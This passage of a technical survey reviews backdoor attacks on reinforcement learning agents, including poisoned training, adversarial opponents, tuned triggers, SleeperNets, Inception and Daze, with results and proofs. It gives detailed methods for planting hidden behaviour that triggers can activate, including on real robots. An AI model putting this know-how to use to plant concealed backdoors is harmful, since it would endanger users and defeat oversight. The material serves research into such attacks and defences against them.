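A normal opponent might pause for five steps but is unlikely to pause for a hundred, so longer triggers overlap less with clean play and give an agent with memory more evidence that the trigger is present. Other explanations are possible, because a longer pause also leaves less of the game in which the agent could forget the trigger, and it changes the game itself. The researchers don't say whether they trained a new agent for each length.

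The researchers also tried two other triggers, a shift to the left and a bent left arm. In You Shall Not Pass, the agent won 21.8% of games after the shift and none after the bent arm, compared with 17.0% in the main test of standing still. In the other contests where they tried these triggers, both worked at least as well as standing still. Bending an arm probably changes the contest less than standing still does, so the agent seems to have reacted to the signal itself.

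The experiment did not include a normal agent playing against an opponent that stands still, so part of the drop could be a reaction to unfamiliar behaviour. In a race, though, a motionless opponent should be easier to beat.

The hidden behaviour often led to a tie instead of a defeat. In the main test of Run to Goal with humanoids, the trigger cut the agent's win rate from 47.1% to 9.9%, but its loss rate also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%. The remaining 69.3% of triggered games were ties.

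### Two policies copied into one network

In the lava grid, one network received opposite rewards for similar observations. Wang, Javed and colleagues avoided this by training two policies separately and then having a third network imitate both.

The first policy is trained to win and the second to lose quickly. The second policy's reward at each step is c − R, where R is the normal reward and c is a negative constant that penalises delay. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. Speed matters because the final network's memory of the trigger fades over time and has to last until the game ends.

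An ordinary computer program then plays as the victim, using the winning policy until the opponent gives the trigger and the losing policy afterwards. The program receives a direct signal when the trigger occurs. The researchers record its games and train a network with memory to predict the program's action from the observations alone. This is behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the recorded actions are the labels.

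The method removes the problem of opposed rewards, because each of the first two policies has one goal and its own weights, and the third network learns from recordings instead of rewards. The recordings include the hidden behaviour, so the network doesn't have to discover it by exploring.

The network must still tell the observations apart, and similar observations with different recorded actions produce conflicting gradients, as in the two-weight example. But with labels, the gradient from a wrong answer doesn't fade. With a faint trigger (e = 0.1) and a step size of 1, the two-weight policy would reach 90% success in triggered episodes after about 11,000 steps, whereas training with rewards made no real progress in any practical time.

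To keep losing after the opponent starts moving again, the network also has to remember the trigger, because the current observation may then look just like one from a clean game.

The results fit this account. Without the trigger, the cloned agent's win rate was within about one percentage point of a normal agent's in three of the four contests, but in Sumo it was 28.1%, compared with 35.5% for the normal agent. With the trigger, the cloned agent still won 10% to 24% of games. A policy built to lose should rarely win, so the network probably failed to detect or retain the trigger in some games. Training the network also took a lot of triggered data. In Run to Goal with ants, a poisoning rate of 10% lowered the triggered win rate only to 44.2%, and a rate of 40% lowered it to 26.0%.

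Imitation doesn't always work better than learning from rewards. When Chen and colleagues tested behavioural cloning on the hardest driving maps, the cloned car failed in 31% of triggered episodes and 35% of clean ones, so the trigger had no visible effect. The best method that used rewards failed in every triggered episode. But cloning also produced worse drivers when there was no backdoor, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each method learns a trigger.

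### An opponent that loses on purpose

The attackers in these contests controlled the victim's whole training. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker has much less access. The attacker is an opponent that a user downloads from someone else and trains the victim against. It can't alter the victim's observations, rewards or weights, and it makes only legal moves.

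Most of the time the attacker plays to win. Occasionally it gives the trigger by making no move for four steps. If the victim then happens to make the four moves the attacker wants, such as moving down four times in Pong, the attacker plays badly for a while. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist. The victim scores ordinary points and learns that those moves lead to reward after the trigger. If the victim makes any other moves, the attacker goes back to playing normally.

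The opposed incentives therefore return, but they come from the opponent's later play. The victim also has to make the right moves by chance before the attacker can reward them. Pong has three effective moves, so a random player makes a given sequence of four about once in 81 attempts.

The researchers measured how often a trigger produced the whole hidden sequence in three Atari games. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN (which learns the values of actions). In every case below, the attacker had a 3% chance of starting a trigger.

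| Game | PPO, no memory | PPO, memory | DQN, no memory | DQN, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 33.8% | 86.5% |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 53.4% | 84.4% |

The headline figure of over 90% comes from one of these twelve combinations, in which the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the trigger took up 30% of the game. The attacker also influenced more of the training than the 3% suggests. In the published algorithm, each step of normal play has a 3% chance of starting a trigger that lasts four steps, so triggers could fill up to about a tenth of training.

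Networks with memory learned the backdoor better in every comparison. The networks without memory still received the last ten frames, which should cover the trigger and the four moves after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that memory helps the victim connect its moves with rewards that arrive later.

The game also matters. In Boxing, success depends heavily on what the opponent does, while a Pong player can do well by following the ball. Overlap may add to the difficulty in Pong, since paddles often stay still for four steps. If this happens while the attacker is playing normally, the victim receives much the same observations as after a real trigger, but the hidden moves earn no extra reward. The researchers don't report how often this happens.

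Simple patterns worked best. In Pong, when the trigger was three steps without a move, the victim learned to move down three times in 67.3% of cases, but learned to pause, move up and then move down in only 22.2%. A second table gives 39.7% for the same trigger and downward moves, so results may vary considerably between runs.

More frequent triggers raised the attack's success rate but harmed normal play. For the PPO agent without memory in Pong, raising the chance of a trigger from 2% to 5% increased the success rate from 34.7% to 55.4%, but lowered the agent's score against a normal opponent from 18.8 to 12.2. An agent trained without the attack scored 18.9.

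In Boxing, Liu and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones, using PPO with memory and limiting each attack to 3%. Triggers worked 99.1% of the time with Kiourti and colleagues' direct changes to observations and rewards, 93.6% with imitation and 91.3% with the opponent that loses on purpose. Because the most successful attack alters the victim's observations directly, the ranking may reflect the triggers as much as the training methods.

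Further training on normal games weakened these backdoors without removing them. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps reduced the success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%. Wang, Javed and colleagues found something similar in three of their four contests. They suggest that normal games seldom contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the agent's response to it.

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate network to choose the best moments for the trigger during the victim's training. Success during training generally rose above 80%, but in Pong tests with triggers at random moments it was only 12% to 26%, lower than when the timing had also been random in training. The network had picked moments when the hidden moves did the victim little harm, so the victim had not learned to make them when they conflicted with good play.

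## Triggers fitted to the learner: BadRL, TooBadRL and a TurtleBot experiment

Liu and colleagues trained a network to choose when their trigger appears. Three other studies optimise the trigger itself to suit the policy that learns it. Their results show how much the choice of trigger matters, but the triggers differ in other ways besides how closely triggered observations resemble clean ones.

### A pattern the policy should not forget

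In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in Atari agents by altering only 0.002% to 0.003% of the training steps, compared with 0.025% for Kiourti and colleagues. At 0.003%, about 33,000 clean steps separate consecutive triggered steps, and each clean update can undo some of what the policy has learned about the trigger. Cui and colleagues argue that networks have difficulty memorising hand-made triggers and forget them easily.

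Their attacker adds a pattern δ to certain game states s, which form the set S†, and wants the agent to respond with a target action a†. If π_b is the backdoored policy and π* the best policy for the clean game, the attacker minimises π_b's reward under attack, subject to three conditions:

- π_b(s + δ) = a† for every s in S†
- average clean reward of π_b = average clean reward of π*
- number of altered steps ≤ εT

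Here T is the number of training steps and ε is the poisoning rate. The attacker can alter only a few steps, so it picks states where the target action a† does the most damage, measured by Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a†). In Breakout, for example, standing still does little harm while the ball is far away but loses a life when the ball is about to land.

To find the pattern, the attacker computes the gradient from a clean state and from the same state with the pattern added, then minimises

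loss(δ) = −MI(g_clean, g_triggered).

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Cui and colleagues reason that if the two gradients are closely related, training on the clean game will also strengthen the backdoor.

This only follows if the gradients point in the same direction, which mutual information does not measure. If two gradients are exact opposites, each can be computed from the other, so they score as high as two identical gradients. The two-weight policy's faintest triggers would therefore score well, even though their gradients almost exactly oppose the clean ones.

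With some triggers, the clean and triggered gradients agree. Suppose a policy picks action 1 with probability σ(w·x), where x is 1 in clean episodes and the trigger changes it to −1. The clean success rate, for picking action 1, is σ(w). The triggered success rate, for picking action 0, is 1 − σ(−w), which is also σ(w). The cosine between their gradients is therefore +1, and learning the clean task also teaches the policy the hidden behaviour.

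But this trigger would work just as well on a policy that nobody had tampered with, so it doesn't meet Kiourti and colleagues' definition of a backdoor. Cui and colleagues don't report the cosine between gradients or test their patterns on normally trained agents, so this effect may explain some of their triggers' success.

One result in Breakout makes this a serious possibility, because the tuned trigger worked every time after 30,000 training steps. The agent had encountered about one poisoned step by then if these are steps of the game, or more if each is an update on a batch of data.

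Cui and colleagues describe their triggers as specific to each state, but their printed algorithm adds the same pattern to every state it selects.

### How much the tuned pattern helps

An experiment in Breakout comes close to isolating the effect of the trigger pattern. It compared two versions of the attack, one with a tuned pattern and one with a hand-made patch. Both chose high-damage states and overwrote the agent's actions. The researchers searched for a good position and colour for the hand-made patch, so it was a fairly strong baseline. The clean scores below are percentages of a normal agent's score, and trigger success is the share of triggered states in which the agent took the target action.

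| Poisoning rate | Hand-made: clean score | Hand-made: trigger success | Tuned: clean score | Tuned: trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.2% | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| 0.03% | 84% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.003% | 98% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

The policy could also learn the hand-made patch, but it needed roughly ten times as much poisoned data, which made it play worse in clean games. In this game, tuning the trigger affected how much poisoned data the backdoor needed more than whether the policy could learn it.

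With 0.3% of steps altered, both attacks wrecked clean play, even though Ashcraft and Karra trained good agents with 10% to 20% triggered data. The difference may come from which steps the attacker alters. BadRL targets the steps that decide a game, so a small share of all steps can be a large share of those.

The pattern also mattered more than control over the agent's actions. An attacker who used the tuned pattern but changed only observations and rewards still achieved 88% trigger success at the lowest poisoning rate.

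Across Pong, Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, the tuned triggers always produced the target action, and clean scores stayed between 94% and 100% of normal. With the same small number of altered steps, Kiourti and colleagues' method succeeded 99% of the time in Pong but only 16% to 35% of the time in the other three games. Their method had worked well with 8 to 12 times as much poisoned data, so the comparison shows only that it needs more poisoned data than the tuned triggers do.

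### What the feasibility theorem assumes

Cui and colleagues also prove that a policy meeting both demands exists if no triggered state belongs to the clean state space (s + δ ∉ S for every s in S†) and each targeted state has only one best action.

The proof builds an altered game in which targeted states always contain the trigger and the target action swaps roles with the best action. The best policy for this game takes the target action whenever the trigger is present and otherwise acts as before.

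The first assumption excludes in-distribution triggers but allows any out-of-distribution trigger, however faint. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the policy, nor does it bound the amount of data needed. In the altered game, the agent never sees a targeted state without its trigger, so it never has to learn opposite responses to the clean and triggered versions of the same state, which is the hard part of learning from a real mixture of clean and triggered data.

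### Choosing a variable and a value

In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tasks whose observations are lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. Their trigger usually replaces one of these numbers with a fixed value. In a preliminary experiment, they tried replacing different numbers with different values. Trigger success and normal performance both varied widely, and some combinations failed completely. They published the results only as a plot for an unnamed task, so the experiment shows that the choice of number and value matters, but not how the outcome depends on how closely triggered observations resemble clean ones.

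Their method determines three things in turn, starting with when to introduce the trigger. The agent trains on the clean task until a statistical test no longer detects improvement, and only then does the method introduce the trigger. When Li and colleagues instead introduced it from the start in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trigger success rose quickly but normal performance stayed near zero throughout training.

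In the two-weight example, learning the clean task first left the policy with almost no chance of discovering the hidden behaviour. Li and colleagues avoid this by regularly overwriting the agent's action with the target action and rewarding it, so the agent doesn't have to find that action by itself.

The second choice in TooBadRL is which observation variable should carry the trigger. It picks the variable with the highest Shapley value. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players according to their average contributions. Here the players are the variables, and a variable's contribution is how much the policy's output changes when the variable takes its real value instead of its average. Variables with higher Shapley values generally produced better backdoors.

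The third choice is the value v. For tasks with a short list of actions, a gradient search maximises

π(a_target | s with the chosen variable set to v)

within the task's normal limits. For continuous actions, it minimises the distance between the policy's action and the target.

The search looks for a value that pushes the policy towards the target action before the policy has learned the backdoor. As with BadRL, some of the final success may therefore come from a weakness in the clean policy. Li and colleagues do not report how often the optimised trigger works before poisoning begins.

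Cui and colleagues had tried a similar objective and argued that it suits only a policy that has stopped changing. Their version achieved 0.4% trigger success in Breakout, but 100% in Pong and Qbert and 90% in Space Invaders. Waiting until clean learning levels off seems to remove most of this difficulty. When Li and colleagues repeated their search up to 100 times during later training, the results barely changed.

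### Ordinary values beat extreme ones

Among these studies, Li and colleagues' comparison of trigger values comes closest to measuring how an attack's results vary with the resemblance between triggered and clean observations. They combined normal performance N and trigger success A into one score, 2NA/(N + A), which is 1 at best and low if either is low. The table gives the scores for PPO agents on four tasks. Acrobot and Pendulum involve swinging a pendulum upwards, and BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot.

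| Value of the trigger variable | Acrobot | BipedalWalker | Pendulum | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.983 |
| Midpoint of observed range | 0.879 | 0.708 | 0.904 | 0.733 |
| Median | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.892 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.852 | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.509 |
| Maximum | 0.687 | 0.527 | 0.692 | 0.410 |
| Minimum | 0.679 | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.427 |
| Random | 0.294 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.162 |

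If resemblance made triggers hard to learn, one would expect extreme values to do better than typical ones. The opposite happened in every task.

However, setting one variable to a typical value can still produce an atypical observation. Acrobot and Pendulum represent each angle by its sine and cosine, whose squares always add up to 1. If the sine is 0.6 and the trigger sets the cosine to 0, no angle has both values. A trigger at the median may therefore still be out-of-distribution, and a network could learn to recognise such impossible combinations. The combined score also doesn't show whether a poor value reduced trigger success, normal performance or both.

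The random values did surprisingly badly. A fixed value chosen at random would usually lie between the extremes, so it should score about as well as the other rows. A likely explanation is that the researchers drew a new value each time. Triggered observations would then spread over the same range as clean ones, and the policy would have no single value to learn as the trigger.

Another experiment fits this explanation. Adding noise to the trigger's value during the search steadily lowered the score, from at least 0.97 without noise to about 0.83–0.86 at a noise strength of 0.05, and to close to or below 0.2 in several tasks at 0.10. This dose-response curve shows the effect of error in the trigger's value, not of distance from clean observations.

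Li and colleagues also tried replacing every variable at once. If each gets a fixed value, all triggered observations are identical and differ from clean ones as much as this kind of trigger allows. In BipedalWalker, trigger success rose from 98.1% to 99.7%, while normal performance fell from 97.9% to 92.9%. Results on the other tasks changed by a few points at most. Replacing one variable already gave nearly perfect trigger success, so this test could show little benefit from making the trigger more visible. Small differences are also unreliable here, because the same method scored 0.946 for PPO on Acrobot in the main comparison and 0.999 in this one.

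### Why natural triggers failed on several robots

The main comparison covered nine tasks and included Ashcraft and Karra's in-distribution triggers as well as BadRL. TooBadRL had the best combined score in every task when averaged over three learning algorithms, though its lead was less than 0.005 in three tasks.

Natural triggers worked well on some simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart (96% success), but almost completely failed on several robots. The table shows trigger success with PPO for the five tasks with continuous actions.

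| Task | Motor settings per action | Natural trigger | BadRL | TooBadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 2 | 19% | 68% | 92% |
| Hopper | 3 | 2% | 74% | 98% |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 6 | 1% | 70% | 89% |

The resemblance between triggered and clean observations could explain these failures, but so could the difficulty of finding the target action through exploration. The agent has to produce something close to a particular combination of motor settings, and each additional motor makes it less likely to do so by chance. Unlike TooBadRL, which supplies the target action directly, Ashcraft and Karra's original method didn't overwrite the agent's actions, so an agent trained that way might almost never receive the reward for the target action.

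Exploration is probably not the whole explanation. Another method in the comparison, which Li and colleagues describe as changing the reward on selected states, achieved at least 87% trigger success on the four robots with more than one motor, but its normal performance on those robots was only 29% to 56%.

### A patch on the floor and readings outside the attacker's control

In these simulations, the attacker can set the trigger variable exactly. Huang and colleagues could not do this with their printed floor patch. Their robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, had to drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy received an 84-by-84-pixel camera image and 36 laser distances. During training, the patch covered 16 by 16 pixels, less than 4% of the image. The hidden behaviour was to turn left, turn right, drive straight at an obstacle or stop.

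Even if the patch stays the same, the sensor readings it doesn't affect differ from run to run because the robot approaches from different positions and angles. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the triggered training objective noisy, so a fixed patch may not activate the hidden behaviour reliably. For example, if the robot usually meets the patch with a wall on its left, it may learn to react only when the patch and the wall are both present. They also mention odometry, the robot's own estimate of its movement, as an uncontrolled reading, but the tested policy did not receive it.

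Their remedy is to train on many versions of the patch. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, generates patches to suit the current camera image x. The policy then trains on the average objective

E[L(θ; p)], with p drawn from P(p | x),

where L compares the robot's action with the target. The policy can no longer rely on one exact pattern and has to learn what the patches have in common.

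Whether this reduces the noise depends on how the patches interact with the other readings. Suppose s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two patches produce updates of 1 + s and 1 − s. Each update has a variance of 1, but their average is always 1, so its variance is zero. If both patches produced 1 + s, averaging them would not help. Picking one of the two patches at random leaves the variance at 1 in either case.

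When the patches don't depend on s, the variance of the averaged update is no higher than the average variance across individual patches, but it may be higher than the variance with one well-chosen patch. The published algorithm draws only one patch for each poisoned step, so the benefit has to come from averaging across steps, where differences between patches can add noise. Huang and colleagues do not prove that their method reduces variance overall.

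A simpler reason for varied patches to help is that the same printed patch looks different from another angle or in different light, so a policy trained on many versions is more likely to recognise it. The real-robot test used a single printed sample from the generator, so the patch could not change in response to the laser readings.

### Results on the robot

Huang and colleagues compared their method with three others, giving each the same network, image distortions and 5% poisoning rate. One of these, SleeperNets, alters completed training episodes before the policy learns from them. They trained policies with PPO and with TRPO, an earlier algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

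| Method | PPO: clean success | PPO: trigger success | TRPO: clean success | TRPO: trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| Kiourti and colleagues | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Varied patches | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

A safety controller between the policy and the wheels limited speed, smoothed movements and prevented collisions. An attack could therefore fail because the policy had not learned the behaviour, because it did not detect the printed patch, or because the controller blocked the action. The success rates don't separate these causes, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that the policies failed to learn.

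Replacing the varied patches with a single fixed one had the largest effect, reducing trigger success with PPO from 83.5% to 43.4%. The fixed patch still changed in size, viewing angle and brightness during training, so this drop came from removing only part of the variation. Keeping the varied patches but removing those changes reduced success to 56.7%. Poisoning random steps, instead of those with the largest positive or negative advantages, reduced it to 51.6%, the second-largest drop.

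Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% increased trigger success to 88.7%, and raising it to 15% added less than one percentage point. Over the same range, clean success fell from 89.1% to 81.6%.

### Visibility, influence and consistency

All three studies change the trigger but not the basic learning algorithm, and in all three a better trigger made the backdoor easier to learn or activate. None of them varies only how closely triggered observations resemble clean ones. A tuned pattern may differ from a hand-made one in its distance from clean observations, its effect on an untampered policy and its similarity in output gradients, and any of these could explain the improvement.

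Variation helped in the TurtleBot experiment, which seems to contradict the harm that noise and random values did in TooBadRL. The results may differ because the patches all looked different from bare floor, while the varying numbers overlapped with ordinary readings. If so, variation would help as long as triggered observations stay separate from clean ones.

TooBadRL does best when it puts the trigger in the variables the policy depends on most. This also seems to conflict with the robot car experiment, where the trigger was easy to learn, perhaps because the clean task hardly needed the cube readings. The order of training may explain the difference. A policy that has already mastered the clean task may have learned to ignore an irrelevant variable, so a trigger there has little influence on its output, like a small e in the two-weight example. A policy that learns both behaviours together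 can develop a response to that variable before it learns to ignore it.

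## What theory guarantees when triggered and clean states are separate, and when they are not

Cui and colleagues proved that a policy meeting both demands exists if clean and triggered states never coincide. Later theorems show that, under similar assumptions, such a policy also earns the most reward in the altered training task. None of these results guarantees that training will find such a policy.

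### Why fixed rewards can fail

Kiourti and colleagues used fixed rewards of +c for the target action and −c for any other. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that no fixed value of c works in every environment.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at the start of an episode. The target action ends the episode with no reward. The other action lets the agent continue and earn 1 at every later step, which is worth 99 in total if the discount factor γ is 0.99. Now suppose that when the trigger is present, the agent gets a fixed reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for the other. The target action is then worth 1 and the other is worth −1 + 99 = 98, so the agent should ignore the trigger.

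A larger c would solve this case, but for any c there is an environment whose later rewards outweigh it. If each later step earns c, the attack fails once γ exceeds 2/3. (The printed proof gives 1/2 because it doesn't discount the first of the later rewards.)

Fixed rewards can also spoil clean behaviour. In another example, a fast route and a slow route lead to the same reward c, but the slow route takes one more step. During training, the trigger appears with probability β at each step on the way and offers an additional reward of c. The slow route gives the agent one more chance to collect this bonus, so it becomes the better choice when γ is greater than 1 − β.

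### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets treats poisoned training as a second Markov decision process. Every clean state s has a triggered copy δ(s). At each step the agent enters the triggered copy with probability β and the clean state otherwise, and the environment behaves as usual in all other respects. In a triggered state, the reward is

1[a = target] − γV(s′).

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy. The agent then collects γV(s′) on average, which cancels the second term. The target action is therefore worth exactly 1 in total, and every other action is worth 0, whatever happens later.

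The attacker also adds γV(clean version) − γV(triggered version) to the agent's reward when the agent moves from a clean state into a triggered one. This correction gives every clean state the same value as in the original task.

Rathbun and colleagues prove from this that a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and that it is optimal in the clean states if and only if it is optimal for the original task.

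The attacker doesn't know V, so SleeperNets estimates it after each episode from the rewards that followed each step. It then changes some of the stored observations and rewards, but not the actions, before the policy learns from them. The attack requires control over the victim's training process.

In six environments, the trigger produced the target action 100% of the time, and clean performance stayed at least 96.5% of normal. A fixed-reward attack with the same kind of access succeeded between 57% and 99.8% of the time. It did worst in Highway Merge, a driving task.

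However, the −γV(s′) term may not explain the improvement. In Highway Merge, the researchers switched off the term but kept the correction for clean states. SleeperNets still succeeded nearly 100% of the time with c = 20, while the fixed-reward attack succeeded 57% of the time with c = 40.

### What goes wrong when one state belongs to both sets

The proof assumes that no state is both clean and triggered, because the altered task has one reward rule for clean states and another for triggered ones. A state in both sets would fall under both rules, so its value would have to equal both its value in the clean task, which might be 50, and the probability of the target action, which is at most 1.

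Suppose a robot at a junction receives signal A or signal B. The clean task gives a reward of 1 for turning left at A and 1 for turning right at B. The trigger turns A into B, and the attacker gives a reward of 1 for turning left. The robot should turn right at a genuine B and left at a triggered one, but it can't tell them apart.

Suppose a genuine B appears in 20% of training steps and a triggered B in 1%. If the robot turns left at B with probability p, these steps earn an average of

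0.20·(1 − p) + 0.01·p.

This is largest at p = 0, so the best policy never shows the hidden behaviour. If a genuine B appeared in only 0.1% of steps, the best choice would be p = 1, and the backdoor would always work but the robot would always go wrong at a genuine B. Increasing the reward for turning left changes which of these outcomes is optimal, but no reward makes the policy meet both demands, which is consistent with the total variation limit for policies without memory.

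*SleeperNets* notes that attacks can still succeed if triggered states are rare enough in clean training, as in the second case. The attack then reduces average performance on the clean task only slightly, though some rare states, such as emergencies, can be important.

Like Cui and colleagues' theorem, this one allows very faint triggers, including those that change only part of the observation, such as the floor patch that Huang and colleagues printed.

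The experiments did not test small differences between triggered and clean states. For the image tasks, the trigger was a checkerboard. For a robot car, it was a lidar reading of four vases around the car, in an environment that contains only one. For a trading task, the researchers added a yes-or-no entry to the observation to serve as the trigger.

### Working within the normal range of rewards

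SleeperNets sometimes needs rewards far outside the environment's own range. In the example with two choices, the environment's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets has to give the agent −99 for ignoring the trigger. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which would turn the −99 into 0 and make ignoring the trigger worth 99 again.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) presents an attack that keeps every altered reward within the environment's normal range. As in SleeperNets, the attacker edits stored episodes, but can also change the recorded actions. The attacker picks a step where the agent's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the observation, and records the target action in place of the real one. The agent learns that the target action leads to good results when the trigger is present.

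Some earlier attacks forced the agent to take the target action during training, which doesn't have this effect because the agent experiences the action's real consequences.

The theorem again assumes that clean and triggered states are disjoint. It states that the target action is optimal in every triggered state and that the best clean behaviour is unchanged. The printed proof leaves out the limits on rewards. With those limits included, no other action is better than the target action, but another can be equally good if the agent is already earning the maximum reward.

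In practice, the attacker must estimate which actions turned out well. The attack reached 100% trigger success in five of seven environments, 93% in a network-defence task and 62% in Highway Merge. Under the same limits, SleeperNets still reached 100% in the Atari game Breakout, but only 1.5% in Highway Merge and 0% in Frogger. When Rathbun and colleagues stopped relabelling actions in the network-defence task, trigger success fell below 5%.

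### Changing only what the simulator does

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Daze, an attack in which the attacker supplies the simulator, which receives actions and returns observations. The victim computes the rewards separately, so the attacker can neither read nor change them.

The simulator occasionally returns a triggered observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator continues from the clean state. Otherwise, it replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while. Random actions usually yield less reward, so the agent does better by taking the target action.

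If triggered and clean states are disjoint, any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always takes the target action when triggered and is optimal for the clean task. The proof also assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy.

The table gives the total discounted reward for each action under each of these methods in the two-choice example, when the trigger is present at the start and γ = 0.99.

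| Method | Target action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 99 |
| Fixed rewards of ±1 | 1 | 98 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 0 |
| SleeperNets, rewards clipped to 0–1 | 1 | 99 |
| Inception | 100 | 99 |
| Daze | 99 | 49.5 |

With PPO, Daze achieved 92% to 99% trigger success on three simulated robots and 98% to nearly 100% on four Atari games. The researchers also ran poisoned policies on two real robots. One drove into another robot when the trigger was present, and the other spun into a wall and dropped the ball it was carrying. They published videos and velocity recordings from these runs, but no success rates.

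### An optimal policy that training may not find

When clean and triggered states are disjoint, a good backdoored policy exists and, by the theorems, is optimal for the altered task. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the training algorithm "must produce" such a policy because it is designed to maximise reward. That follows only if the algorithm reaches an optimal policy.

It may take far too long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that a standard policy gradient method can need a number of steps on the order of

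(1/η)·|S|^(2^Ω(1/(1 − γ))),

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and Ω means "at least proportional to". This holds even with exact gradients and a favourable starting point. It is a worst case, and nobody has shown that backdoor training resembles it. But the policy in the proof has separate parameters for every state, so training can be this slow even when similar observations don't interfere with each other.

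The two-weight policy with a faint trigger (e = 0.1) shows the gap more directly. Each episode lasts one step, so SleeperNets has no future reward to cancel, and the rewards already match its formula. Existence and optimality therefore both hold, up to an arbitrarily small error, but training with 20% triggered episodes failed.

The experiments also show that proving a policy optimal doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In Highway Merge, the inception attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs. Rathbun and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that agents learn the clean task very quickly, which is also why the two-weight policy failed. However, the attack only approximates the altered task in the theorem, which may explain some of the failures.

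Daze's theorem holds for any share of triggered steps, but in practice the share affected training. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, raising the share from 0.5% to 2% lowered trigger success from 89% to 55% at one setting of the penalty for ignoring the trigger. Results also depended on the algorithm. TD3, an off-policy method, reached at least 99.5% trigger success on all three simulated robots, compared with 92% to 99% for PPO. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that PPO gets a noisier signal about the penalty for ignoring the trigger.

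### Harm without recognising a trigger

In all these attacks, the policy has to respond differently to triggered and clean observations. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that doesn't require this. The trigger changes how likely each next state is, for example by slightly desynchronising a robot's motors. Every transition that is possible with the trigger is also possible without it. The policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so in any state it behaves the same way whether or not the trigger is active.

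The attacker designs the policy and trigger together. The policy's value in the clean environment must be at least (1 − ε) times the best possible value, where ε is the largest fraction of that value the policy may lose. Among the policies that meet this condition, the attacker wants the one that does the most harm when the trigger is active.

To see how the allowance helps, suppose a robot can reach a flag by two routes. The safe route is worth 15. The shorter route runs beside a trap and is worth 17 if the robot stays on course, but −10 if it slips into the trap. With a 10% chance of slipping, the shorter route is worth 0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × 10 = 14.3 on average, about 95% as much as the safe route. If the trigger raises the chance of slipping to 30%, the shorter route's average value falls to 8.9.

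The policy must take the safe route when ε = 0, but when ε = 0.2 it can take the risky route and still pass the test, which leaves it vulnerable to the attack. The robot never has to detect the trigger, because it takes the same route whether or not the trigger is present. The total variation limit doesn't prevent this attack, since the attack doesn't require different actions in the same state.

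Wei and colleagues tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid with flags worth 20 and 2 and traps with a penalty of 10. The attacker knew the robot's position 80% of the time and could use its memory of recent observations to decide how to disturb it. With ε = 0.2, the policy's value was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. With ε = 0, its value with the trigger was 7.67.

The best clean value must be at least 13.49, so the trigger reduced the value of an optimal policy with no allowance by at least 43%. Because the trigger hurts even a normal policy this badly, much of the damage is ordinary sabotage by Kiourti and colleagues' definition. The allowance accounts for the further drop from 7.67 to 1.27.

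The disturbance was also larger than the paper indicates. Normally the robot moved as intended 80% of the time and slipped to each side 10% of the time. The attacker could raise the chance of slipping to each side to 30%, leaving a 40% chance of moving as intended. The researchers say that no probability changed by more than 0.2, but the chance of moving as intended could fall by 0.4. A user might well notice a robot that slips on 60% of its moves instead of 20%.

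In a variant, the attacker had its own rewards, earning 20 when the robot reached the less valuable flag and 10 when it fell into a trap. The trigger then reduced the robot's value to −1.40 and gave the attacker 4.73.

### Switching between clean and attack updates

Wei and colleagues use either the clean or the attack gradient at each step, because the two can cancel when added together. Their algorithm first estimates the policy's clean value by simulation. If the value is high enough, the algorithm updates both the policy and the trigger to increase the attacker's reward. Otherwise, it updates only the policy, using the clean reward.

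The same rule helps the two-weight policy learn a faint trigger. With exact gradients, a step size of 1 and a required clean success rate of 80%, the triggered success rate reaches 90% after about 4,000 steps. Clean updates stop once the policy meets the requirement, so w1 never grows large enough to make the triggered gradient vanish.

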